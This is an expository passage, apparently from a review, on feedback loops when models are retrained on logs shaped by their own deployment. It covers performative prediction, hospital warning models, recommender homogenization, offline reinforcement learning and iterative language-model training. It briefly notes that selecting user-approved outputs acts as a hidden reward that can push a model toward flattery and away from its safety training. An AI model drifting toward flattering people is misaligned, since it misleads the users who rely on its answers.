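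A different forecast, 83.3%, gives the lowest average squared error. Heads then comes up only 76.7% of the time, but the exaggerated forecast makes the coin more lopsided and so easier to predict. This reduces the error by more than the exaggeration adds. A model that predicts people's behavior may likewise lower its loss by making them more predictable, which isn't necessarily good for them.

Retraining may also never settle. Suppose the outcome is 0 whenever the forecast is at least one half, and 1 whenever it is lower. Successive models then forecast 1, 0, 1, 0 without end. *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a survey by Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), describes a navigation app that finds the fastest way home from a concert. If everyone takes the road it recommends, that road becomes congested, and an app retrained on the evening's traffic could send the next crowd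 down a different road.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining can fail to settle if any one of their conditions is missing. The loss of a large neural network isn't convex in its parameters, so the theorem guarantees nothing for language models. For finite logs, the proof also requires the sensitivity ε to be below γ/(2β), and the number of records required grows exponentially with the number of features in each. Ten features, a sensitivity of 0.5 and a tolerance of 0.1 would require roughly 20¹⁰, or ten trillion, records per round. The framework also assumes that people have no memory, so a model produces the same data whenever the developer deploys it. Users who have adapted to earlier models over several years would violate that assumption.

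Even when retraining converges, it may converge on the worst model available. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) prove this in *Outside the Echo Chamber* with a formula that can also describe an assistant choosing how much effort θ, from 0 to 1, to put into follow-up questions. Users respond by volunteering an amount z = 0.75θ of background information. The questions bring a benefit of θz but use up θ²/2 of users' patience. At full effort the net benefit is 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25, and at no effort it is zero. But each round of retraining treats users' current habits as fixed, and for a fixed z the best choice is θ = z. Effort therefore falls from 1 to 0.75, then to 0.56 and 0.42, and eventually to almost zero, along with the information users volunteer and the net benefit.

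In this example γ and β are both 1, so the sensitivity of 0.75 meets the condition for settling. Perdomo and colleagues had proved that stable and optimal models lie within 2Lε/γ of each other, where L limits how fast the loss changes with the data. Here that bound is 1.5, more than the whole range of θ, so it doesn't restrict how far apart the two models can be. Miller and colleagues recommend that developers estimate how people respond to different models and then optimize with that response in mind.

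A predecessor's log is poor evidence for such an estimate. Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that a developer can check whether a model is stable from the data it produces, but checking that it is optimal requires knowing how every other candidate would do on the data that candidate would produce. A long series of similar successors provides little information about the alternatives. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) observes that most work in the field has focused on when retraining reaches stability.

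Including older logs in the training data can help retraining converge. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) proves that training on data from several earlier rounds makes a wider class of problems converge, and reports faster convergence in experiments. For example, if each model is trained only on the latest log and overcorrects the previous model's error by 20%, the errors are 1, −1.2, 1.44 and keep growing. If the developer instead trains on equal parts of the two latest logs, the errors are 1, −1.2, 0.12, 0.65, −0.46, −0.11 and eventually shrink toward zero. Older logs may also contain options that recent models no longer try.

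### Warnings that prevent what they predict

In hospitals, the loop can get worse the better the model works. Suppose a model warns doctors about 200 patients with a certain pattern of blood results, half of whom would die without extra treatment. The doctors treat all 200 and save 60 of the 100 who would have died. In the new log, only 20% of patients with the pattern die, so a successor trained on that log predicts a modest risk. If the hospital's alarm goes off at a predicted risk of 30%, the successor doesn't trigger it, doctors give no extra treatment, and half of the next 200 patients die. A third model trained on the log of those deaths triggers the alarm again, so the warnings alternate as in the 1, 0, 1, 0 sequence.

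Vaid and colleagues simulated such loops with the records of 130,000 critical care admissions at Mount Sinai's hospitals in New York and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. *Study evaluates the effectiveness of predictive AI in healthcare settings, identifies shortcomings* (Belli, 2023) describes their three scenarios: a hospital retrains a model that it has already used, builds a new model after another has been in use, or runs two models at once. In each scenario, using a model can change the conditions that it or another model learned from, and the predictions get worse. For example, if warnings about kidney failure save lives, a separate model that predicts deaths will learn that early kidney trouble is less dangerous than it is without the warnings.

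Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* quotes Vaid describing "a model-eat-model world" and a colleague warning that hospitals will get false alarms and unnecessary tests if they use and update such models carelessly. In the example above, the hospital could keep warning about the dangerous pattern by lowering its alarm threshold to 20%, but the alarm would then also go off for patients whose risk really is 20%.

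Vaid recommends that hospitals track which patients a model's predictions affected. The developer could then see that the 20% death rate applies to patients who received extra treatment, but not what the rate would be without it, because the doctors treated everyone with the pattern. Records from before the first model came into use could supply that figure, if medical care hasn't changed too much since. Schools face the same difficulty. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe US districts that predict which students are unlikely to graduate and then help them. If the help works and a student graduates, the prediction will look like a mistake in the next training set.

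Other work on updating clinical models has found that retraining helps. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* tested a model that predicts from emergency triage whether a patient will need admission. The model was trained on data from 2016 and 2017, then evaluated on six more years of patients. Without retraining, it ranked a random admitted patient above a random discharged one 87.5% of the time, compared with 89.3% when retrained every six months and 89.2% when retrained every three months. The model lost accuracy mainly between 2020 and 2022, during the pandemic.

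The two findings are compatible. The admission study replayed past records, so its predictions couldn't change what happened to anyone, and retraining only had to keep up with changes the model hadn't caused. In Vaid's simulation, the models caused the changes. A hospital that uses a model will usually experience both kinds of change, and it may not be able to separate them using its log alone.

### Recommenders with and without retraining

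Recommender systems retrain frequently on choices that their own recommendations influenced. To isolate the effect of this feedback loop, a researcher has to compare two simulations that differ only in whether the recommender keeps learning. Comparing people who follow recommendations with people who ignore them doesn't separate the effect of retraining from the effect of getting recommendations at all.

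Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated 100 users who each chose one new item at every step. In one version, users spent 50 steps without a trained recommender, then the researchers trained it once and users followed its rankings for another 50 steps. In the other, users spent only ten steps without a trained recommender, and the researchers retrained it at each of the remaining 90. They measured how similar users became by comparing the overlap between the items that pairs of users had chosen with the overlap under an ideal recommender with access to everyone's true preferences.

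When the recommenders were trained only once, users became slightly more similar than ideal and then returned to the ideal level. With repeated training, every recommender except one that ranked items at random made users more similar than ideal. The similarity grew with each cycle, without a matching gain in utility, the value users got from their choices. The users who lost the most utility were generally those whose choices had moved closest to someone else's. In a preliminary test, reweighting the data to correct for the recommender's influence reduced similarity and raised utility.

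The comparison is imperfect because the two versions also differ in how long the start-up phase lasts and how long users receive recommendations. The result also depends on how the simulated users choose. They know about 98% of an item's value in advance, but they discount items lower on the list, so an item in tenth place counts for only 16% of that value. Real users often know much less about their options, and may gain more from a recommender that has learned from others.

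Weng, Mauro and colleagues (2026), in *Recommendation Feedback Loops Shape Urban Income Segregation and Venue Visitation*, used a cleaner control. They simulated 4,000 residents in each of Boston, San Francisco and Detroit and 8,000 in Chicago, following daily schedules recorded by GPS. Whenever a resident went out to eat, a recommender suggested up to 20 places within reach that still had room. The researchers retrained the recommender every week on the previous four months of visits, over about three years. In the control, they trained it once, on real visits, and kept everything else the same.

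By the end, 21–71% of the food venues, depending on the city and the algorithm, had no visits from simulated residents over a three-month period, compared with 5–30% in the control. Retraining accounted for 55–75% of the loss under every algorithm in every city. A venue that goes four months without a visit drops out of the training data, and the recommender stops suggesting it. A similar mechanism eliminated rewriting in the coding example. The losses were greatest in neighborhoods that already had few visits.

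The size of these losses depends partly on the strong assumption, in the main runs, that residents follow a recommendation on every food trip. A forgotten venue therefore can't get visits from passersby. The simulation also counts venues as unvisited without accounting for other customers. The control makes the same assumptions, so they affect the comparison less than they affect the totals.

Retraining had more varied effects on segregation, which Weng and colleagues measured by how unevenly residents shared places with people from four income groups. An algorithm that recommends the places a resident already visits most raised segregation to 15–21% above the real level, and retraining caused about three quarters of that increase. Two algorithms that rely more on other people's visits reduced segregation, and retraining reduced it further.

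A test on past visits would have selected the most segregating of the four algorithms in every city, because people tend to return to the same places and the test rewards predicting those returns. Weng and colleagues also tried adding a bonus for less popular venues to the recommender's scores. In Boston, this cut the number of unvisited venues by 54–75% but lowered measured accuracy by up to 15%. The bonus works somewhat like exploration, which real services have tested on live users.

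### How people can diversify while demand concentrates

In several simulations, recommenders made each person's consumption more diverse while making the population's total consumption more concentrated, a combination that researchers call the diversity paradox. For example, 100 shoppers might each buy one bag of coffee a month and nine units of a favorite product that none of the others buy. If a recommender persuades them all to switch four purchases from their favorite to coffee, each shopper's purchases become evenly split between two products, but coffee's share of all sales rises from 10% to 50%.

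In *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025) simulated 24 months of shopping with monthly retraining, based on the Amazon purchases of 2,191 people. They varied the share of purchases that followed a recommendation. They measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when purchases are spread evenly over products and approaches 1 when a few products account for nearly all of them. Raising the share from zero to 100% made individuals' purchases 11% to 35% less concentrated, depending on the algorithm, but for most algorithms it made the purchases of the whole group more concentrated.

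The details varied greatly between algorithms. LightGCN, which learns from the network of links between people and products, recommended only the 20 most popular products, and the average overlap between two people's purchases rose by up to 110%. Under NeuMF, a neural network that was initially the most accurate algorithm, the overlap fell by up to a third. NeuMF also increased sales of niche products, but mostly to people who already bought them.

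The individual measure captures only part of what "diversity" suggests. It covers only the products that a person has bought at least once, so it reflects how evenly purchases are spread over those products but not how many there are. A person who buys only coffee has a coefficient of 0, the same as someone who buys 50 different products once each. A recommender can therefore improve this measure without introducing anyone to a new product.

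In a follow-up, *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) compared Amazon purchases with listening records from the music service Last.fm. At the end of the simulation, individual consumption was again generally more balanced at higher adoption rates. But at every fixed adoption rate, individual consumption became steadily more concentrated over time. The researchers conclude that the apparent gain in individual diversity comes from comparing different adoption rates at a single moment, and that the loop reduces individual diversity over time.

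The study's design doesn't fully support that conclusion. Individual consumption also became more concentrated at an adoption rate of zero, when users never followed a recommendation, and the trend was similar at the other rates. Some of the increase in concentration must come from how the simulated users choose for themselves. The study has no control in which the recommender trains only once, so it can't separate the effect of retraining from that of those choices. Its comparison between services is more informative. On Amazon, full adoption more than doubled the overlap between users under three algorithms. On Last.fm, which has a much larger catalog for far fewer users, no algorithm raised it by more than about 15%.

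### Recommenders built on language models

In *EchoTrace*, Park, Lee and Lee (2026) ran a similar loop with recommenders that use language models. One of them, A-LLMRec, generates recommendations from a list of films that a user has watched. After each of five periods, the researchers added its recommendations to users' histories as if the users had watched every recommended film, then retrained the model. Its recall, the share of users' real choices that its recommendations included, fell by up to 6.2%. When half of the added films were ones that users had really watched, recall rose by 23.7%.

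Park and colleagues also measured which film in a user's history received the most attention, meaning the greatest weight in the model's internal calculations. When all the added films were the model's own recommendations, the top film was one of these for 86–92% of users. When half the added films were the user's real choices, the figure was 45–65%. The model was thus using its own earlier output as evidence about the user, much like the imitators that treat their own choices as an expert's. However, attention is only a rough guide to what determines a model's output, and A-LLMRec uses a small, old language model with 6.7 billion parameters.

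The rise in recall shows how much difference real choices make, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the feedback loop, because the half-real version also gave the model new information about users. Experiments on model collapse, in which language models trained on their predecessors' text produce less varied text, raise the same question of how much real data a developer must keep.

### The assumptions about users

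A simulation can prove that a loop follows from a set of assumptions, but not that real people behave as assumed, and small changes in the assumptions can change the result. When Barlacchi and colleagues' simulated shoppers ignore the recommender, they choose from a list in which 40% of the products are popular with everyone, 40% are the shopper's own regular purchases and 20% are unfamiliar. That list favors popular products even without a recommender. The researchers acknowledge leaving out price, brand loyalty and the search for novelty, and they cite work by Zeng and others in which a different model of how people choose significantly changed the predicted diversity.

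All of these recommender simulations also fix in advance how many choices each user makes, so simulated users never quit a service that keeps recommending the same 20 products or use it more because it has improved. Real users do both, and those who quit stop contributing data. Depending on who quits, this could strengthen or weaken the feedback loop.

Differences in method make it hard to tell why studies disagree. *T-RECS* (Lucherini, Winecoff and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 15 simulations of recommenders and related systems and found that 12 used software built independently for the study. Those that examined filter bubbles, in which a recommender keeps showing people more of what they have already seen, each defined and measured them differently. Lucherini and colleagues built a shared simulation tool that lets researchers vary one assumption at a time, and used it to replicate two earlier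 studies.

Experiments on real services have also produced conflicting results about diversity. Barlacchi and colleagues cite an experiment by Lee and Hosanagar on a retail site that, like their own first simulation, found more diversity for individuals and less overall. Weng and colleagues cite a randomized experiment on Spotify that found the reverse.

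## Reinforcement learning experiments on fixed logs

Video games and simulated robots offer a direct test of how well one agent can learn from another's log. Researchers train the learner on the log, let it play, and compare its score with that of the agent that produced the log. The game or simulator determines the outcome of each action, so the scores don't depend on assumptions about how people choose, as the results for the simulated shoppers did. In many of these experiments, the learner did much worse than the agent whose data it used.

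### The tandem experiments

In a 1963 experiment, Held and Hein linked pairs of young animals so that both saw the same things but only one controlled their movements. Only the animal in control developed adequate vision. *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney, 2021) adapts this experiment to machines. Two agents of the same design learn an Atari video game. The active agent plays, and a memory called a replay buffer stores its latest million steps. Both agents train on the same batches from this buffer in the same order. The passive agent plays only in tests and never learns from them. Apart from these roles, the agents differ only in the random values their neural networks start with.

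Each agent is a Double-DQN, a network that estimates how much future reward each possible action will bring. The agent takes the action with the highest estimate, but with probability ε the active agent picks an action at random instead.

Across 57 Atari games, the passive agent generally performed much worse than the active one. Ostrovski and colleagues call this the tandem effect, and they also found it with other agents and in simpler environments. The two networks gave similar values to the actions that the active agent usually took, but their values for other actions differed more. After 100 million steps, they gave their highest values to different actions in more than 75% of situations, on average. In about 12 of the games, the passive network greatly overestimated the values of some actions, and the errors grew during training.

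Errors about rarely tried actions are called extrapolation errors, and a few of them can badly hurt performance. Suppose the active agent's usual action is worth 10 points and three others, which it seldom takes, are worth 8. The passive agent has learned the first value accurately, but its estimate of each of the others is independently 3 points too high or too low, with equal probability. The chance that at least one of them looks better than the usual action is 7 in 8. An agent that could act would try that action, get 8 points and correct the estimate, but the passive agent can't try it, so its estimate stays wrong. When it finally plays, the mistake leads it into situations that the log rarely covers, where its other estimates are even less accurate.

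To test whether the different starting values caused the failure, Ostrovski and colleagues also ran a forked version. They trained one agent normally for part of the training period and then copied it. The original stopped learning but kept playing, and the copy trained on the data from that play. The copy started with the original's skill and had an endless supply of data from its own starting policy, but its score still collapsed soon after the split in all but the easiest games. This setup closely resembles starting a successor from its predecessor's weights and training it on the predecessor's logs.

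In another forked test, the copy learned only from the last million steps before the split. Its score fell more slowly, although it had far less data. The original was still learning during those steps, so they came from many slightly different policies, which together tried more of the alternatives.

### Separating three possible causes

Ostrovski and colleagues considered three explanations, which can act together. One is bootstrapping. A DQN computes the target for each estimate partly from its own estimate for the next situation:

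target = reward + γ × (estimated value of the best next action)

An overestimate can therefore spread from rare actions to common ones. To test this, the researchers computed the passive agent's targets with the active agent's network, so that both agents had the same targets. The passive agent stopped overestimating but still failed in all but the easiest games. In the forked version, they also removed bootstrapping by training the copy to predict the total reward that followed each logged action. The predictions became accurate for the logged play, but a policy that picked the action with the highest prediction did as badly as before. The tandem effect therefore occurs even without bootstrapping, although bootstrapping makes the errors larger.

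The second explanation is the data distribution, meaning which actions the log contains and how often. When the active agent acted more randomly, the passive agent came closer to its score. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit, because random moves also lower the active agent's score. The forked version avoids that problem because the original has already finished learning, and more random play after the split still helped the copy keep its skill. Randomness in the game itself made little difference. In one test, the game sometimes repeated the agent's previous action instead of using its new choice, which varies the situations but doesn't add untried actions to the log. Giving the passive agent a larger replay buffer mostly delayed its decline.

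The third is function approximation. The values in a neural network share weights, so training on common actions also shifts the estimates for rare ones, which doesn't happen in a table that stores a separate value for each action in each situation. Ostrovski and colleagues ruled out too little training as the cause, because extra updates on the same data made the passive agent worse. They then used the active network's first layers in the passive network and trained only the remaining layers. The more of the five layers the networks shared, the better the passive agent did, and it matched the active agent when only the last layer was trained separately. They also trained the passive network to match the active network's values for every action, including those that the active agent hadn't taken. This closed much of the gap, and in some games all of it. The results on network size are unclear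 because the main text reports a smaller gap for wider networks and a larger one for deeper networks, while the appendix describes the reverse.

These results suggest that the failure comes from training a neural network on a log that contains few alternative actions. In the proof by Xiao and colleagues, a passive learner needs an enormous number of episodes, but a shortage of episodes doesn't explain this failure, because the forked copy got worse even with unlimited data.

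A modest amount of the learner's own experience helped far more than a larger log. When 10–20% of the passive agent's training data came from its own play, the gap shrank substantially, and at 50% it disappeared. Ostrovski and colleagues conjecture that deep reinforcement learning is unstable on almost any fixed dataset unless the learner is strongly constrained, and their agents had no such constraints. A method such as SPIBB, which copies the predecessor wherever data are scarce, would not have favored the actions whose value was overestimated.

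### Success with large and varied logs

Agarwal, Schuurmans and Norouzi had reported much better results on the same kind of games in *An Optimistic Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2019). They trained DQN agents on 60 Atari games and saved every step, from the first random moves to expert play, in logs of about 50 million steps each. They then trained new agents on these logs alone, without constraining the agents to stay close to the logged behavior.

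Scores are scaled so that random play is 0% and the fully trained original is 100%. The same DQN algorithm had a median score of 83% and beat the original in 17 of the 60 games. With a different optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the network's weights), the median rose to 112%. QR-DQN, which estimates the whole range of possible future rewards instead of their average, reached 119%. The best method, which trains on random mixtures of many value estimates, reached 124% and beat the original in 49 games.

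Log size explains part of the contrast with the tandem experiments, whose buffer held one million steps at a time. Agarwal and colleagues found that a random tenth of their data, about five million steps, was enough to match the original in most of the five games tested. With a random hundredth, scores dropped sharply.

The variety of a log probably matters as much as its size. An agent that learns from scratch makes nearly every mistake at some point, so its log shows what bad actions lead to. The forked copy had an endless log of one competent policy and learned little about the alternatives. In another test, Agarwal and colleagues trained new agents on logs from only the first tenth of the original agent's training, when it still played poorly. In most of the five games, the new agents beat the best policy in that log. Imitation did badly on the full logs because it copied the original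 agent's poor early moves along with its expert later ones.

The choice of algorithm also contributed to the difference but can't account for all of it. When Ostrovski and colleagues used QR-DQN as the passive learner, it did significantly better than the standard agent in some games and worse in others.

The scores also depend on when training stops. Agarwal and colleagues' agents got worse if they were trained too long, as the passive agents had. The researchers tested their agents in the real game at regular intervals and reported the best results. A developer with only a log can't do that, and would have to guess when to stop or test half-trained models on users.

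The comparison gives developers a reason to keep logs from several generations of models, including clearly worse ones. But those logs are likely to be less varied than the Atari data, because companies don't release chatbots that answer at random, and each release usually retains many of the previous one's behaviors.

### Expert logs and exploratory logs

In *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025) repeated the tandem comparison on 31 simulated robot and game tasks with a newer agent, DreamerV3. This agent learns a world model, a network that predicts what will happen next, and then trains on those predictions. The passive agents still fell behind, even though a world model might be expected to help them, since the way a robot's leg moves doesn't depend on which agent controls it.

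In a simple maze, for example, the active agent reached the goal along a route whose squares appeared in the log a median of 650 times. The passive agent wandered onto squares with a median of about 55 visits and never reached the goal. In one unfamiliar area, its world model showed the ball close to the goal when it was far away. Giving the passive agent the active agent's world model removed most of the performance gap in some tasks but not in others, so errors in the policy also contributed.

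When Chen and colleagues kept only the second half of the log, where the active agent was already skilled, the passive agents did worse than with the full log. Data from an agent that sought out unpredictable situations worked much better in many tasks. In two hard ones, making a four-legged robot run and having an arm pick up and place an object, purely exploratory data did worse than ordinary data because much of it was irrelevant to the task. For the running robot, an agent that sought both reward and novelty produced a better log than one that sought reward alone.

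Adding 10% self-generated data brought the passive agents back to the active agents' level. Chen and colleagues reduced the average amount to under 6% by collecting such data only when the world model's error in test runs exceeded 1.35 times its error on the log. The amount ranged from 0.5% in one game to 9.8% in the pick-and-place task. These percentages exclude the test runs, which for a commercial product would be conversations with real people.

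### How many deployments a good policy needs

A game agent can collect new data at any moment, but a company has to release a model before it can collect data from that model's use. *Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Model-Based Offline Optimization* (Matsushima, Furuta and colleagues, 2020) proposed judging algorithms by how many different policies they deploy to collect data. A learner that deploys 10 policies for 100,000 steps each collects a million steps of data in only 10 deployments. SAC, a standard algorithm that updates its policy after every step, can need a million deployments to collect the same amount. Each deployment corresponds to one generation of a commercial model.

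Their method, BREMEN, does the following after each deployment:

1. It trains several models on all the data so far to predict how the environment responds to actions.
2. It trains a new policy to imitate the one that it just deployed.
3. It improves the imitation in small steps, using the models' predictions instead of the real environment.

The size and number of the steps limit how far the new policy can move from the old one. For an idealized version of the method, Matsushima and colleagues prove that T steps of size δ shift the probability of any set of actions by at most T × √(δ/2), plus the error left by imitation. With δ = 0.0002, 25 steps can shift it by at most 0.25 plus that error.

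BREMEN learned to control four simulated robots from a random start in 5 to 10 deployments. Other offline methods, reapplied after each deployment, often made no progress, partly because they need large logs. On a two-legged running robot, BREMEN scored 5,800 points using a log of 50,000 steps from a policy that averaged about 4,100. BRAC, an established offline method, scored below zero with that log but reached 7,200 with a million steps.

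These experiments were easier than commercial deployment in some respects. The learner could calculate the reward of any situation exactly, whereas a chatbot's developer has to infer it from ratings. The robots were also simulated, so they could fall over without hurting anyone. Matsushima and colleagues acknowledge that their final scores were sometimes lower than SAC's and that even a few deployments carry some risk.

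Theory suggests that the number of deployments needed depends mainly on the length of the task. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (Yin, Wang and Wang, 2025) reviews methods that learn from a few large batches. For problems small enough to fit in a table, one method comes close to the best possible rate of learning with on the order of H × log log T batches, where H is the number of steps in the task and T is the number of rounds. Ignoring constants, a 20-step task needs about 53 batches for a million rounds and only 66 for a trillion. The review also gives a lower bound on the number of batches that rises in proportion to H, so long tasks require repeated deployment even when each batch is very large.

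The world may also change between deployments. *Adaptive Memory for Online Reinforcement Learning under Sparse Model Changes* (2026) proves that a learner can then limit its long-run losses by keeping summaries of on the order of 1/ε past deployments, where ε caps the size of each change. The proof assumes that every deployment tries each action in each situation with some minimum probability.

Frequent deployments also create more chances to replace a good model with a worse one. *Safe Meta-Policy Design with Risk Control* (Zhou, Li and Zhu, 2026) calculates release schedules that keep the expected number of bad releases within a set limit. In its approximation, the chance that a new model is worse than the old one is Φ(−μ√h/σ), where h is the time between releases, μ the average improvement per period, σ its random variation and Φ the normal distribution function. If μ is half of σ and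 a period is a month, each monthly release has a 31% chance of being worse, or about 15 bad releases expected in four years. With a release every four months, the chance is 16% and the expected total is about two.

Zhou and colleagues assume that deployment decisions don't affect the data for training later models. That may hold when the data come from a separate clinical trial. But if the data are the deployed model's own logs, waiting to release a model also delays the new data that improve the next one, so the best schedule could have more releases than their calculation implies.

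### Logs from tutoring systems

In *Counterfactual Learning of New Adaptive Instructional Policies using Logged Data*, Girard, Minn and colleagues (2026) used four sets of real students' logs from tutoring software that chooses each student's next exercise. They estimated student ability and exercise difficulty on a common scale, then learned a policy that picks a difficulty for a given ability. The reward was zero for a wrong answer and, for a correct one, the difference between the exercise's difficulty and the easiest level, so the best policy assigns hard exercises that the student can still solve.

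The table compares the estimated gain from the best learned policy with the rise in the old policy's estimated reward between the first and last exercises. That rise is a sign of how strongly the software adapted. Girard and colleagues calculated the gains on students whose records they had left out of training.

| Log | Students | Rise in the old policy's reward | Estimated gain from the new policy |
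|---|---|---|---|
| Assistments2009 | 4,066 | 9% | 7% |
| RoboMission | 20,556 | 16% | 22.5% |
| Assistments2015 | 14,567 | 29% | 23.8% |
| Pix | 100,000 | 86% | 38.9% |

In Assistments2009, the software gave nearly the same narrow range of difficulties to everyone. All four learned policies stayed close to the software's choices, and two scored slightly lower than the old policy. The estimated gains were larger in logs where the software had varied its choices more. Four logs are too few to establish a rule, especially as they differ in size and in the range of difficulty available.

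Assistments2009 also shows extrapolation error outside games. A standard formula for predicting answers recommended harder exercises, with a predicted reward of 0.79 compared with 0.65 for the old policy. Estimates from reweighted student records were only 0.54 for the recommended policy and 0.64 for the old one.

No student has used any of the new policies in these comparisons. The gains are off-policy estimates, calculated by reweighting what happened under the old policy, and there are reasons to think they are too high. The researchers judged each student's ability from the complete record, including answers given after the exercise in question, which deployed software wouldn't have yet. They also had to estimate the old policy's probabilities because the logs didn't store them. For Pix, one standard reweighting method put the old policy's value about 10% below a reference value, and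 another put it about 10% above. Students may also have chosen some exercises themselves because they knew what they could solve, which would be a confounder that the logs don't record. Solving harder exercises also doesn't necessarily mean that a student has learned more.

Girard and colleagues recommend that tutoring software include deliberate exploration and that its makers publish how it chooses exercises. In the Pix log, every student got the same first exercise, so the researchers had to leave out that round.

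### Starting with broad knowledge

The game agents started with random weights or with knowledge of a single game. A language model starts with much broader knowledge, which could make extrapolation errors rarer, but experiments on games can't measure by how much.

The experiments show that a good starting point does not protect an agent if training can overwrite it. The forked copy began with everything the active agent knew about the game. It collapsed almost as badly when the researchers froze some of its early layers as when they froze none, and it largely kept its skill only when they froze all but the last layer. By analogy, a language model should lose less of its prior knowledge if a developer changes it slightly than if they train it heavily on logs, though nobody has shown that the same layers or proportions matter for language models.

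The comparison is weakest for a successor that imitates its predecessor's replies. It doesn't choose actions by their estimated value, so its training doesn't favor actions with inflated estimates. The comparison is closer when a developer trains a reward model on logged ratings and then trains the successor to maximize the reward model's scores. In the forked test without bootstrapping, the network accurately predicted the results of logged actions, but the policy that maximized its predictions still failed. A reward model that predicts ratings well on old conversations could likewise give inflated scores to replies that no user has rated.

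Task length also matters. An Atari agent makes thousands of choices in a game, so a small error can carry it far from anything in the log. A chatbot that answers one question has little opportunity to drift this way, but a coding agent may edit a file incorrectly and then spend forty steps working in a project unlike any its predecessor had to repair.

The tutoring study involved real people, but its policies had only five adjustable numbers and chose only a difficulty level. Its finding about narrow logs should still apply to language models, because the old software's records can't confirm even a correct guess about exercises it never assigned.

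## Experiments that train successive generations of language models

Researchers have run small versions of the cycle of deployment, selection and retraining on language models. Some models became several times better at a task, others hardly changed, and others lost much of their earlier knowledge. The outcome depended largely on how the researchers chose outputs for the next training set and on what each new model inherited from earlier ones.

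### Five generations of planners

In *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs*, Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen3 4B, a small open model, 1,000 puzzles in each of three domains. In Blocksworld the model rearranges stacks of blocks, in Rovers it schedules the work of robots on Mars, and in Sokoban it pushes boxes around a walled grid. The model reasons in writing about each puzzle, then gives a list of moves as its plan. VAL, a program common in planning competitions, checks whether the plan reaches the goal.

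In each generation, the researchers did the following:

1. They had the current model attempt all 1,000 puzzles.
2. They discarded every attempt that VAL rejected.
3. They pooled the rest with the accepted attempts of earlier generations, keeping only the shortest plan for each puzzle.
4. They trained the next model to imitate the pooled attempts, including the written reasoning.

The table gives the average number of puzzles solved over three runs of the experiment, and the number solved in all three.

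| Domain | Original model | Generation 5 | Increase | Solved in all three runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 52.0 | 154.0 | 196% | 5, rising to 38 |
| Rovers | 41.0 | 205.6 | 401% | 1, rising to 105 |
| Sokoban | 32.6 | 96.6 | 196% | 9, rising to 60 |

Most of the improvement came in the first three generations. Later models also found longer plans. In Blocksworld, the original model's plans mostly had up to 20 steps, while many of generation 5's had up to 35, so the models had learned more than how to format an answer. Corrêa and colleagues explain that a model first learns from the easy puzzles it can already solve, which helps it solve harder ones. The next model then trains on those harder solutions.

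Most of the improvement came from selecting which attempts to train on. In a control experiment on Blocksworld, the researchers trained on both correct and incorrect attempts. The fifth generation solved only 79.3 puzzles, although it had 4,017 training examples, compared with 356 with selection.

These were unusually good conditions for learning from a log. VAL makes no mistakes about whether a plan works, whereas a user may approve of a wrong answer. The researchers also tested each model on the same puzzles that had supplied its training data, so the scores don't show how well it would do on new ones. In Blocksworld, generation 5 had trained on correct plans for 356 of the puzzles but solved fewer than half that number, so it had not memorized all those plans. Even under these conditions, it failed about 85% of all the puzzles.

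### Selection as a hidden reward

Corrêa and colleagues prove that imitating only accepted outputs is a form of reinforcement learning. They compare it with REINFORCE, a method from 1992 that changes a model's parameters in the direction that raises its expected reward. For N attempts, where yᵢ is the attempt at puzzle xᵢ and Rᵢ is its reward, REINFORCE estimates this direction as

(1/N) × Σᵢ Rᵢ ∇ log π(yᵢ | xᵢ)

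The term ∇ log π(yᵢ | xᵢ) is the direction that makes attempt i more likely. If the reward is 1 for an accepted attempt and 0 for a rejected one, the rejected attempts contribute nothing, which leaves the sum of ∇ log π over the accepted attempts, divided by N.

A developer who imitates the N₊ accepted attempts follows the same sum divided by N₊, so only the length of the step differs, not its direction. With 52 accepted attempts out of 1,000, the REINFORCE step is 0.052 times as long as the imitation step, which a developer could offset by changing the learning rate.

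The match is exact only while the attempts come from the model in training. For a mixture that includes older attempts, the proof gives each accepted attempt an effective reward proportional to

(1 − λ) + λ × π_old(y | x) / π_new(y | x)

where λ is the share of older data. The ratio is the usual importance weight turned upside down. With λ = 0.5, an accepted attempt counts 5.5 if the old model was ten times as likely to produce it as the new one, and 0.55 if it was a tenth as likely. Imitating old logs therefore pulls a successor back toward the solutions that its predecessors favored, even among solutions that are equally correct.

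The proof applies to any way of selecting outputs, not just VAL. Whatever determines which outputs are kept acts as a hidden reward in place of R, which is why selecting approved replies gradually eliminated refusals in the ibuprofen example. The hidden reward is roughly whether code works when programmers publish the code that worked, but it favors flattery if people post the replies that flattered them. The developer can't inspect this reward because they never wrote it down. Corrêa and colleagues warn that it could conflict with the rewards in a model's safety training.

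Users can also select by choosing among several outputs, as when the image generator Midjourney offers four pictures and the user enlarges one. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyzes what happens when each generation trains on such choices. If users choose among very many candidates, picking each with probability proportional to e^reward, then an output's probability after t rounds is proportional to its original probability times e^(t × reward). The same reward is counted again in every round, as Kim and colleagues warned would happen when each predecessor serves as the reference for the next model.

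Training from human feedback usually includes a penalty, with strength β, for moving away from the original model. Selection over t generations produces the same distribution as this training does with β = 1/t, so each additional generation is equivalent to weakening the penalty. Suppose a model writes in a warm style 10% of the time and users value warm replies one unit of reward more than others. After five generations with no original data, 94% of its replies are warm.

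Adding original data limits the drift but doesn't stop it. If half of every training set comes from the original distribution, the warm style levels off at about 34%. Original data may also fail to protect a model from people who select outputs maliciously. In image experiments, *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) found that a limited amount of original data did not protect the model.

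### Copying a trait without selecting for it

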